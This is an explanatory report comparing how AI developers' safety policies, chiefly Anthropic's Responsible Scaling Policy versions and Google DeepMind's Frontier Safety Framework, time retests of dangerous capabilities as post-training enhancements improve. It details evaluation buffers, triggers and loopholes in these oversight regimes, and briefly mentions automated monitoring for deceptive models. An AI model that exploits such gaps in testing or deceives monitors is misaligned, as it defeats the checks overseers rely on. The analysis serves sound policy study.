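# Time limits for retesting AI models as fine-tuning, scaffolding and elicitation improve

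## How a model that has already been tested can become more capable

Before release, developers of the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The results hold only for the techniques available to the testers at the time. People keep finding better ways to use a model afterwards, so from 2023 some developers promised to test again after three or six months, even if they had not trained a larger model. Such a rule is a calendar trigger, and its window is the number of months it allows between tests.

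Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and asks it to find a protected file in a simulated company network and copy it out. The task has twelve steps, each depending on the one before. The model completes a few, loses track of which passwords it has already tried, and stops. In July another tester gives the same model the same task, and it copies out the file, although nobody has retrained it since January.

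### From pretraining to a working system

A model of this type consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called the base model.

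Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which for the network task might be records of security professionals at work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Both methods change the weights, so a model that passed in July after fine-tuning would be a new version of the January model with the same base.

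A model that has already been tested can become more capable through changes to its prompts, tools or scaffold. Prompting means changing the text the model receives, for example by adding a worked example of a similar task or an instruction to reason step by step before acting. Tool use lets the model act through software such as a web browser or a command line. A scaffold is the software around the model that connects it to its tools, keeps notes for it and has it try again after an error.

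Small improvements matter a lot when a task has many steps. If the January model completes each of the twelve steps with probability 0.8, it completes all of them with probability 0.8¹², or about 7 percent. A scaffold that detects a failed step and allows one more try raises the chance for each step to 0.96, and the chance for the whole task to 61 percent. In best-of-N sampling, the model attempts the whole task N times and a checker picks the best attempt. Twenty attempts at 7 percent each give a 76 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and the checker can easily identify a success here by whether the file has arrived. Both calculations assume that one failure does not make the next more likely. In practice a model tends to fail repeatedly in the same place, so the true gains would be smaller.

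Retries and extra attempts use inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to twelve models on seven sets of tasks, with far more inference compute than testers usually allow. They warn that a model may fail under a tight limit only because it ran out of compute. All ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving at the highest limit, as were three of the five models that tried a single long attack on a simulated network. The extra compute barely improved results on a set of medical questions.

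These techniques, from fine-tuning to best-of-N, are collectively called post-training enhancements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger.

The July pass has two possible explanations: the model already had the ability in January but the first tester failed to draw it out, or someone invented a better technique in the spring. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, and it is often weak. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, cites the testing organisation Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with them. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, acknowledges on its policy page that some of its own 2024 tests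 lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, though it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that most post-training amplifies behaviour already latent in the base model. It compares this to a Formula 1 team that keeps the same chassis and engine all season and gains speed by improving the aerodynamics. The essay quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that most of the improvement in two successive Claude models came from post-training. It also acknowledges that post-training can teach new skills, and that these are hard to distinguish from latent ones. The difference matters when setting a retest date, because more effort in the original test would have exposed an ability that known techniques could already reach, but a developer can account for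 a technique that did not yet exist only by testing again later or making an allowance in advance.

### What the test decides

Developers use dangerous-capability assessments to decide which safeguards a model needs. They test whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer has said in advance that stronger safeguards are needed. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

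Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic first checked quickly whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If it was, the company carried out a comprehensive assessment. It had to map the likely ways the model could cause harm and test for the skills they require. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, and to forecast informally how much better the model would do by the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it and strengthen its protections against misuse and theft.

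Developers set the alarm below the capability threshold because the next test is months away. The distance between the two levels is the safety buffer. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024) bases the buffer on the testing interval, so a model should set off the alarm while it is still short of the threshold by at least the progress expected in one full interval. Google also counted gains from reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding as part of a model's capabilities. The first test should therefore capture some later gains, and the buffer has to cover the rest.

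A buffer can be as simple as a lenient pass mark. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how Anthropic's original policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and raised an alarm if the model passed half the tasks. The alarm would therefore go off before a model could do the work reliably. Even so, the January model, at 7 percent, would have failed its task under this rule, although twenty attempts with a checker would have taken it most of the way to reliable success.

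The right size for a buffer is much less settled than the need for one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' policies, gave Google 25 percent for its account of post-training gains. The assessors had to infer that Google's buffer was meant to cover those gains. They added that such gains come more easily with reasoning models, which work through a problem in long written steps, because a user can often get more out of one by paying for more inference compute. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google reserves the option to test more often or move the alarm threshold if progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate.

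### Why a count of training compute misses these gains

Developers have also tied new tests to growth in training, usually measured by effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in the algorithms. Under Anthropic's definition, a pretrained model's effective compute has increased K-fold if it performs as well as the reference model would have with K times the training compute. If a developer doubles the computation and also finds an algorithm that gets twice as much from each unit, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment at a fourfold rise.

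The effective compute multiple for the model in the example is still exactly 1 in July, although the model now passes a task that it used to fail. This is because Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, and the model's pretraining ended before January. Counting fine-tuning as well would add little. Davidson and colleagues reviewed published techniques and found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent, so the count would typically rise from 1 to less than 1.01. The reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models uses more compute, so a compute count would register part of it, but a new scaffold or prompt would still add nothing.

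The low cost also means that more people can make the improvement. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost around $50 million, which few organisations could pay. One ten-thousandth of that is $5,000. They conclude that a regulator that watched only for large training runs would not notice cheap enhancements to an existing model.

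Researchers can try to measure improvements in fine-tuning, scaffolding and elicitation in the same unit, called compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it did not yet have a metric precise enough for this, so it used elapsed months instead.

### Who makes the improvement, and who can still act

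A retest protects people only if somebody can run it and act on the result. Whether anyone can do both depends on how the model was improved.

A developer that fine-tunes its own model again knows when the model changed, holds the weights and can test before release. Google treats versions as one model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same original training run. It checks new versions after a post-training run, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. It repeats the full assessment only if the version is materially more capable and the company believes the increase could undermine its earlier case that the risk is acceptable. A better scaffold in one of the developer's own products involves no post-training run, so it does not necessarily trigger this check. If a retest goes badly, the developer can still act. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy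 provided for blocking some responses or falling back on a weaker model in the area of concern, and for withdrawing the model if such measures were not enough.

Business and research customers reach most commercial models through a programming interface. They can build scaffolds on top of it, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Davidson and colleagues cite the example of Boiko and colleagues, who connected several copies of GPT-4 to laboratory equipment to make a system that planned and carried out chemical syntheses. In such a case, the developer can retest its own model and close the customer's account, but the scaffold runs on the customer's machines. To test the complete system, the developer would have to rebuild the scaffold or ask for it. The developer can still see the requests sent to the model and the model's responses. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers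 who monitored this traffic and cut off risky uses early could manage with a smaller buffer.

Someone who steals a model's weights can fine-tune them and run them privately. The developer can retest its own copy but has to guess which techniques the thief has. Withdrawing the public service or deleting the original would not stop the stolen copy, though deletion would prevent another theft. Anthropic left a margin in its assessments because someone might steal the model, or modify it through the company's own fine-tuning products, in the months after testing. The margin covered only techniques within reach of a moderately resourced group, and Anthropic acknowledged that their future effect was very difficult to estimate. Google says outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a capability than the company puts into assessing it.

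**Anyone can modify a model once its weights are public.** *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, describes publishing the weights as irreversible. The developer also loses sight of how people use the model, and a correction reaches only the users who choose to install it. However, testing becomes easier to share, since academics, regulators and rival companies can examine the same weights with the same tools an attacker would have. The paper notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the danger among well-resourced groups. It concludes that developers should set warning thresholds more conservatively before an open release. A test six months later can warn the public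 and inform the next release, but the developer cannot recall the model. The safety margin at release therefore has to cover everything people will learn to do with the model for as long as it remains useful, whatever retesting interval the developer chooses.

The length of the window does matter for a model whose weights the developer still controls. Let B be the safety buffer, and let G(w) be the most capability that a model just below the alarm level can gain in w months through any route open to it. The w months run until the developer has finished the new test and put any stronger safeguards in place, so w is somewhat longer than the interval in the policy. A window of w months is short enough only if G(w) is no larger than B.

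## The time limits written into safety policies, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first safety policy for advanced models on 19 September 2023, with a three-month time limit for retesting. It was the first company to publish such a policy, and eleven others have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. Anthropic modelled its commitments on the "responsible scaling policy", a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing organisation ARC Evals (now METR) were developing at the time. It also credited emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. It did not say whether the three-month figure came from any of these sources.

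### Anthropic's three-month clause

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It placed the company's own models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of an ability to replicate themselves without human help. During training and fine-tuning, Anthropic would test for the next level's capabilities whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements".

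Anthropic judged that Claude 2, its best model at the time, did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but saw a real chance that the next generation would reach level 3. It would therefore keep testing regularly, to limit how far a model could pass a threshold before anyone noticed.

The definition of level 3 also made repeated testing necessary. A model was level 3 if it already had one of the dangerous abilities or could gain one through further post-training work costing less than 1 percent of its total training cost. Anthropic defined that work as the best elicitation techniques it knew of "at the time", including fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use and prompting. An unchanged model could therefore move from level 2 to level 3 as techniques improved, and Anthropic would find out at the next test.

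Anthropic did not explain why it chose three months for the calendar trigger. For the compute trigger, it aimed for a safety buffer larger than the interval between tests, so that training could continue while the tests ran. For the calendar trigger, it did not estimate how much a model gains from three months of better fine-tuning and tools, or say how much of the buffer it was reserving for those gains. The same policy required a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to report to the board every quarter, so three months may simply have been a convenient business interval, but this is a guess, since Anthropic drew no connection between the two.

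Anthropic wrote that higher levels of risk might call for more frequent testing, for example at every doubling of effective compute, or for a more conservative buffer to allow for the pace of post-training and elicitation. In the previous section's notation, it could reduce the window w or increase the buffer B. Its example of more frequent testing concerned only the compute trigger, and it did not suggest a shorter period in months.

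Under this policy, if a retest showed that a model already in use could pass the level 3 tests after all, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to make complete withdrawal unnecessary in most cases. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly, then investigate what had gone wrong and change the policy to prevent a repeat.

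It was less clear which models the three months applied to. The clause covered testing "during model training and fine-tuning", which, read literally, excluded a finished model that nobody was fine-tuning. Yet "tooling" improves a finished model just as much as an unfinished one, and the rule about underestimated models implied that Anthropic would keep learning about models after release. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* asked whether a test was due if three months passed during a training run, or whether the limit applied only after training ended. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that its definition of the interval had been ambiguous.

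### Google DeepMind's three months of progress

Google DeepMind also chose three months in May 2024. In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that it was "aiming to evaluate" its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and "for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress".

The clause uses "aiming to", which is weaker than Anthropic's "will", and mentions only fine-tuning, whereas Anthropic's also covered tools. It also sets the interval in months of progress, which may not match calendar months if a team stops working on a model for a while.

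Google DeepMind set the pass mark for its early-warning tests according to the interval between them, so almost any interval could be safe. A developer that tests once a year has to set the pass mark much further from the threshold than one that tests every month. The clause gives no special reason for choosing three months, and this approach did not require one. It did require an estimate of how far a model can advance in that time, but Google DeepMind promised only an "adequate" buffer between the pass mark and the threshold.

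Google DeepMind has since revised the framework several times. In version 2.0, it replaced version 1.0's pass condition with an "alert threshold". It also said it might use automated monitoring to catch deceptive behaviour in models that reached its first critical level for deception. Such monitoring can run continuously, so it does not depend on a test date.

By version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, Google was checking new versions of a model after each post-training run and could choose to test more often if progress was eroding the buffer. Neither provision specifies a number of months, since the first depends on an event inside the company and the second on its judgement of the pace of progress. A developer that judges the pace well could react faster this way than with a fixed date, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a test was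 overdue.

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary published on Substack, these trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a critical level. Like a larger buffer, an earlier trigger gives the company more time between the first warning and the threshold. It helps with post-training gains only if the company retests the model and finds that it has reached the tracked level.

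### Anthropic's six-month clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, took effect on 15 October 2024 and doubled the window from three months to six. Anthropic would carry out a comprehensive assessment once "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. It said that testing every three months had left its teams too little time for thorough tests. That explains why it wanted a longer window, but not why it chose six months. Anthropic did not argue that models were improving more slowly than it had expected. A longer window can still improve safety if testers use the extra time for better elicitation, because a thorough first test finds abilities that a rushed one would miss until the next round.

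The new wording settled an earlier doubt about whether finished models could be retested, since it said Anthropic would run its quick preliminary checks "on both new and existing models, as needed". The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Without such an order, a model needed no further testing until it reached either the six-month mark or the fourfold increase in compute. For example, a powerful new scaffold that appeared in the second month would not by itself require a test before the six months were up.

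The standard for passing also allowed for future improvements. To keep its existing safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The first test therefore already had to account for ordinary progress. The retest was meant to catch surprising advances and to correct the company's estimate of ordinary progress.

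**The policy did not make clear whether the six-month period ran separately for each model.** Anthropic described the preliminary check as a comparison with "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". If Anthropic comprehensively assessed model A in January and the stronger model B in May, separate periods would make A due again in July. If the period instead ran from the most recent comprehensive assessment of any model, nothing would be due until November. Assessing another new model in October would postpone the date again, so a company that released new models often enough would never have to retest A.

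There is a reasonable case for the second reading as long as B has not crossed a threshold. If B is better than A at everything relevant, and testers using the latest techniques found no danger in B in May, A is probably safe too. Once B crosses a threshold, its result no longer shows whether A, with a new scaffold, has crossed it as well. Anthropic would put stronger safeguards on B but leave A under the weaker ones, so A would need its own test at the point when the policy might not have required one.

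Under this clause, the window w from the previous section was also longer than six months, and lasted at least seven even if everything went to plan. Anthropic wrote that it should "ideally" finish the testing and the resulting decision within about a month of the trigger. A model assessed at the end of January would be due for retesting at the end of July, and the company would decide by about the end of August. If the result was bad, it then still had to strengthen its protections, though it promised to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime.

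Version 2.0 contained two other time limits, neither of which required a retest of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic hoped to publish updates on its models' hacking abilities about every six months. It would also review and reapprove its level 3 safeguards at least once a year. This review could show that attackers had learned to get around the safeguards, but it would not measure whether the model had become more capable.

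Anthropic issued version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in March 2025 and version 2.2 in May 2025. Neither changed the timing in the six-month clause, and its wording in version 2.2 is the same as in version 2.0. The clause was in force for a little over sixteen months.

### From retesting models to publishing reports

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and removed the six-month trigger. Under this version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available at the time, as well as models used inside the company if they could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. It sets out the evidence on what the models can do, how they might cause harm and what safeguards are in place, and gives an overall assessment of the risk.

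In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic did not mention the old trigger or explain its removal. It mainly argued that some of its earlier promises made sense only if competitors did the same. Anthropic also said that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. Those tests could therefore no longer show that the risk was low, but they did not prove that it was high either. Slower studies, such as an extensive trial in a physical laboratory, took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

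Repeating a quick test that a model has already passed reveals little, and a laboratory trial may not fit into six months. Both difficulties would weaken the case for a fixed retest, although Anthropic did not make this connection. They matter less for other kinds of test. In the hacking exercises that McFadyen and colleagues ran, models were still improving at the highest compute limit, so a repeat with a better scaffold could produce a different and useful result. However, as Williams and Freund point out, the new policy no longer mentions cyber operations. The 2024 and 2025 versions listed them as a capability under continuing assessment.

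Anthropic also changed what it must do after a worrying result. It no longer has to treat a model as dangerous whenever it cannot show otherwise, but it must explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether that assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the risk unavoidable, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. Anthropic commits to maintaining at least its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons.

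Williams and Freund find the reports valuable, particularly because they cover models that are not yet public. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version.

### How old the evidence in a Risk Report can be

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, introduced a coverage date for Risk Reports. Each report now describes the company's models and actions as of that date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said it wants the reports to be more thorough than its system cards, the documents it publishes when it releases a model, and to remain useful for several months, which is easier if staff do not have to incorporate last-minute changes.

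The 30 days add to the reporting interval. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 1 September with a coverage date of 2 August, then takes the full six months to publish the next one, on 1 March. Just before the new report appears, the latest regular account of the company's models is about seven months old. If someone at the company found a much better way to use an existing model on 3 August, the public might not read about it in a Risk Report for almost that long. With reports every three months, the longest delay would be about four months.

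Anthropic may also include more recent information but does not guarantee that it will be complete. The report can therefore omit a model that Anthropic releases between the coverage date and publication, even though the public is already using that model.

The policy requires Anthropic to publish a separate analysis between reports, called an off-cycle update, when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The company must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose a significantly greater risk of dramatically accelerating AI research, or of causing serious harm through misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

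These updates would not necessarily account for a better scaffold for an old model. The rule for public models applies when Anthropic releases a model, and improving the software around an existing model is not a release. The rule for internal models is broader in this respect because it depends on what the company determines. If Anthropic realised that a model its staff had been using for months was far more capable than it had thought, the 30 days would begin then. But that rule does not cover chemical or biological weapons.

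The comparison for public models has also become less demanding. In version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new model with those in the most recent Risk Report. In version 3.4, the comparison also includes models it has analysed in a system card or any other public document. Suppose the company releases three models between two reports, each slightly more capable than the last, and publishes a system card with a risk analysis for each. The third might be far more capable than any model in the last report, even though no model was significantly more capable than its predecessor. Readers would have the three system cards, but no full assessment of the company's overall risk until the next Risk Report.

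### Whether old models need a new test

**Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to report regularly on old models, but it does not require Anthropic to retest them.** For each model a report covers, Anthropic must document the evaluations of the model's capabilities and behaviour, their results and any other evidence it considered. The policy sets no limit on how old those results can be. A test run in January could appear in reports published that August and the following February.

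Anthropic can update a risk assessment by reasoning from older results, though some of the policy's wording points towards more frequent testing. The company promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and mentions capability evaluations as one way to do this. It also says it will carry out the risk assessments in the report "with respect to each in-scope model". To update the assessment of an older model, it might argue, for instance, that a newer and stronger model remained below the threshold with the latest techniques, so the older one must be below it too. The policy allows this, since Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together as long as it justifies the grouping.

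The information about which models are in use and how the company protects them can therefore be at most seven months old, as calculated earlier, but the test results behind the risk assessment may be much older. A careful author would still have to account for new techniques, because the report is supposed to describe the risk on the coverage date. An analysis that relied on a January test and ignored a scaffold in wide use since May would not be the "direct, candid, and informative" account that Anthropic says it intends to give. Readers can look for such omissions in the published report, although Anthropic can withhold sensitive details.

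The contents list of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* suggests how the company divides its attention. The chapter on misaligned models runs to more than sixty pages. The section on models other than Mythos 5 and "Model 2" starts on page 75 and ends by page 76.

The new rule is broader in that every report must include every publicly available model, however old, whereas the six-month clause could be read as applying only to the latest model. However, Anthropic has replaced the full test with a regular review, which may include no new testing.

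Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4 as current. The table compares the time limits in the companies' policies.

| Policy | Window | What starts the clock | What the company undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | 3 months | Unspecified, presumably the previous test | Test for the next safety level's capabilities |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Presumably the previous round of tests | Aim to run its early-warning tests |
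| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to February 2026 | 6 months | The last comprehensive assessment, of either the same model or any model | Carry out a comprehensive assessment, ideally within about a month |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | 3 to 6 months | The previous Risk Report | Report on all models public at the time of publication |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | 3 to 6 months | The previous Risk Report | Report on all models public on a date up to 30 days before publication |
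| Anthropic 3.4, internal models | 30 days | The company's own finding that a model could pose significantly greater risks | Publish an analysis of that model |

### A quarterly interval in California law

Williams and Freund write that the companies' safety policies served as a foundation for SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and the EU's AI Act. They say SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. They consider the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what those quarterly reports should contain, and with the "Safety and Security Reports" that companies prepare under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

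California's interval thus matches the shortest one Anthropic now allows itself and is half the longest. Like the interval for Risk Reports, it sets the time between reports, so a company could meet every quarterly deadline without retesting an older model. The law also leaves the timetable in Anthropic's own policy unchanged, because Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents, even where a law goes further than the policy.

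## What counts as accumulated progress, and how it is counted

A developer that promises to retest a model after six months' worth of improvements has to decide which improvements count and how to tell when they amount to six months' worth. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic counted fine-tuning "and other capability elicitation methods", which it said included better prompting and agent scaffolding. It had no metric for the combined effect of such different methods, so it measured progress in calendar time, regardless of how much the methods improved in that period. Other developers counted different improvements, and some timed retests differently.

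### Which improvements the policies include

A policy can use post-training enhancements to set the date of the next test, or to decide what the current test must allow for. Anthropic used a narrower category for the current test. Any elicitation method counted towards the six months, but when Anthropic judged how far a model might improve after testing, it had to allow only for "widely accessible" methods. It defined these as methods a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. A scaffold that ran only on a specially built network of machines would count as progress, but Anthropic could leave it out of that judgement.

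In version 1.0, Anthropic had set the limit at 1 percent of the model's training cost. For a model that cost $50 million to train, the limit is $500,000, which a well-funded criminal group might spend. For a model that cost $1 billion, it is $10 million. The limit rises with training costs even though attackers' budgets do not rise with them. A limit based on what a moderately resourced group can do matches attackers' resources more closely, but it is harder to check because Anthropic gave no figure for "moderately".

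It is also unclear which of a scaffold's costs count under the 1 percent rule. Engineers may spend months writing a scaffold, and running it may take a great deal of inference compute, but it involves no further training. Every scaffold therefore falls within the limit if only training costs count, but some exceed it if wages and running costs count too.

Version 1.0 of Google's framework set no limit on cost and counted any "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding that would turn the model into a functioning system. This looks further ahead than Anthropic's first policy, which counted the best techniques the company knew of at the time. If researchers had sketched a scaffold for attacking computer networks but nobody had built it, Google would have had to allow for it immediately, whereas Anthropic could arguably have waited until it existed. In version 2.2, Anthropic moved towards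 Google's approach by allowing for everything short of "surprising advances". Neither company explained how it would decide what was foreseeable or surprising, and a developer can nearly always claim that a sudden improvement surprised it.

### Whose progress counts

The developer's methods, the public's and an attacker's can improve at different speeds. The six-month clause did not specify whose progress had to accumulate. This did not affect when the next test was due, since six months is the same for everyone, but it did affect which methods the testers should use.

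METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and quotes several on how they test models. OpenAI uses the "best presently-available scaffolds" to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. Meta prepares a version of the model with the tools and scaffolding that a particular attacker might get from the current ecosystem, and may consider whether that attacker could afford them. Microsoft matches its testing effort to the resources of the people it is worried about.

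An attacker's resources are a sensible standard for biological weapons, where the danger comes from outsiders, but they suit Anthropic's threshold for AI research less well. A model would reach that threshold once it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic's own staff, using tools that nobody else has, are best placed to get that performance from a model. Because "widely accessible" excludes methods that depend on confidential information, Anthropic did not have to allow for future improvements in those private tools, even though those improvements would matter most for this threshold.

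Few companies promise to track changes in risk that originate outside the model, such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies on this. Ten scored 10 percent or less, while Google scored 50 percent and Meta 25 percent.

### When the clock runs, and what restarts it

Anthropic's clause counted calendar months, whether or not anything had improved. At worst, this leads to an unnecessary test, though the company couldn't know the test was unnecessary until it had checked. Google's clause counted months of fine-tuning progress, so its clock could stop when the team stopped working on a model. That saves effort on an abandoned model, but outsiders may still be improving it.

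A comprehensive assessment restarted Anthropic's six-month clock, but a quick preliminary check did not, because Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had assessed comprehensively. The policy did not specify whether the six months began at the start or the end of that assessment. If they began at the end, the testers' methods could already be a month old by then. Anthropic could then rely on the same methods to judge the model for about eight months, rather than the seven calculated in the previous section.

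It is unclear whether each of Anthropic's models had its own six-month period. Other policies are clearer about old models, and some no longer cover them after a certain point. Under version 3.0 of its framework, which METR quotes, Google reassessed improved versions of a model only until it retired the model or deployed a more capable one. Under the EU's code of practice, a company must update its report on a model at least every six months, but only if the model is among its most capable on the market. Microsoft, by contrast, runs a quick assessment of every model its framework covers at least every six months, specifically to check for progress in fine-tuning and tooling.

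Dropping old models is reasonable if an attacker would always do better with the newest one. But an attacker might do better with an older model if it has weaker safeguards, or if the company sells fine-tuning for it but not for its replacement.

### Where large reinforcement-learning runs belong

Anthropic's first policy had a compute trigger and a calendar trigger for testing, and reinforcement learning could set off either. The compute trigger was a fourfold rise in effective compute, which Anthropic defined as roughly the computation that older methods would have needed to produce an equally capable model. This measure included improvements in fine-tuning. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computation for pretraining and later 20 units for reinforcement learning. Actual computation has risen by only a fifth, but if the updated model performs as well as one trained the old way with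 500 units, effective compute has risen fivefold and a test is due at once.

In version 2.2, Anthropic tied effective compute to pretraining. On a narrow reading, the multiple therefore stays at 1 throughout the reinforcement learning, and retesting the improved model could wait until the six-month date. But the main text described the trigger as a notable improvement on "automated tests in risk-relevant domains", and a company can also run such tests after reinforcement learning and convert the scores into effective compute. Both readings fit the wording. The narrow one leaves the largest post-training gains to the slower of the two triggers, which is a poor result for a safety policy. Anthropic did call the measure an open research question and said it might replace the measure.

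The broader definition in version 1.0 would count improvements from reinforcement learning, but the suggested measurement could miss them. As an example of how to track effective compute, Anthropic suggested cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Reinforcement learning rewards finished tasks, so a model can become much better at breaking into networks while its loss stays the same or gets worse.

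Google's version 1.0 is ambiguous in a similar way. It uses scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation, to combine these factors and algorithmic progress into one number. Better reinforcement learning could count as algorithmic progress, but Google may have meant to count it under the separate clause for fine-tuning.

### Three test cases

The table shows when each of four policies would call for a new test in three cases: a new scaffold for unchanged weights, the 20-unit reinforcement-learning update described above, and a technique that outsiders publish but the developer does not use.

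| Case | Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Google 1.0 (2024) | Anthropic 2.2 (2025) | OpenAI version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scaffold, same weights | Next three-month test, if the clause covers finished models | No clear trigger | Six-month date, or earlier if the responsible officer orders it | Before use, if OpenAI built it and it is a substantial advance |
| Large reinforcement-learning update | At once, if effective compute has risen fourfold | At a sixfold rise, if it counts as effective compute, otherwise after three months of fine-tuning progress | At once or at the six-month date, depending on the reading | Before release, if the update could plausibly reach a new threshold |
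| Public technique the developer does not use | Next three-month test, if the clause covers finished models | No clear trigger | Six-month date, or earlier if the responsible officer orders it | None without a new or changed deployment |

Google's trigger for retesting mentions only fine-tuning. Its testers should have allowed for any foreseeable scaffold at the outset, but if they failed to foresee this one, its arrival would not require a retest. OpenAI's policy covers this case better because it applies to agentic systems (models set up to act on their own) as well as models, including significant agents that the company uses only internally. METR also quotes a promise by Amazon to re-evaluate deployed models before any major update that could meaningfully enhance their "underlying capabilities". Amazon could reasonably interpret this as either including or excluding the scaffold, since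 a scaffold arguably makes better use of a model's underlying capabilities without changing them.

Whether the reinforcement-learning update requires a new assessment depends heavily on which earlier model the developer compares it with. If the developer released the fivefold improvement as ten equal updates, each would multiply effective compute by only about 1.17. Anthropic compared a model with the last one it had assessed comprehensively, so if it counted reinforcement learning at all, the ninth update would take the total past fourfold. OpenAI's list of deployments that need assessment includes incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If OpenAI compared each update only with the one before, none of the ten might qualify. Its general rule could still apply, because it covers any update with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards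 do not address.

A calendar deadline is most useful when the new technique comes from the public. Suppose a group of volunteers publishes a much better hacking scaffold in March, and the developer's own products use a different one. A trigger based on the developer's training runs or releases would not require a retest, because the developer has not changed anything. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge later, but its policy applies to new or updated deployments, so it would not cover this case. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the six months would still run out, and the testers would then have to consider the scaffold because a realistic attacker could use it.

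The EU's code of practice could lead to an earlier reassessment. A signatory must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined. A powerful public scaffold could provide such grounds in March, but only if someone at the company notices it and works out what it means for the model.

### Keeping count without a compute measure

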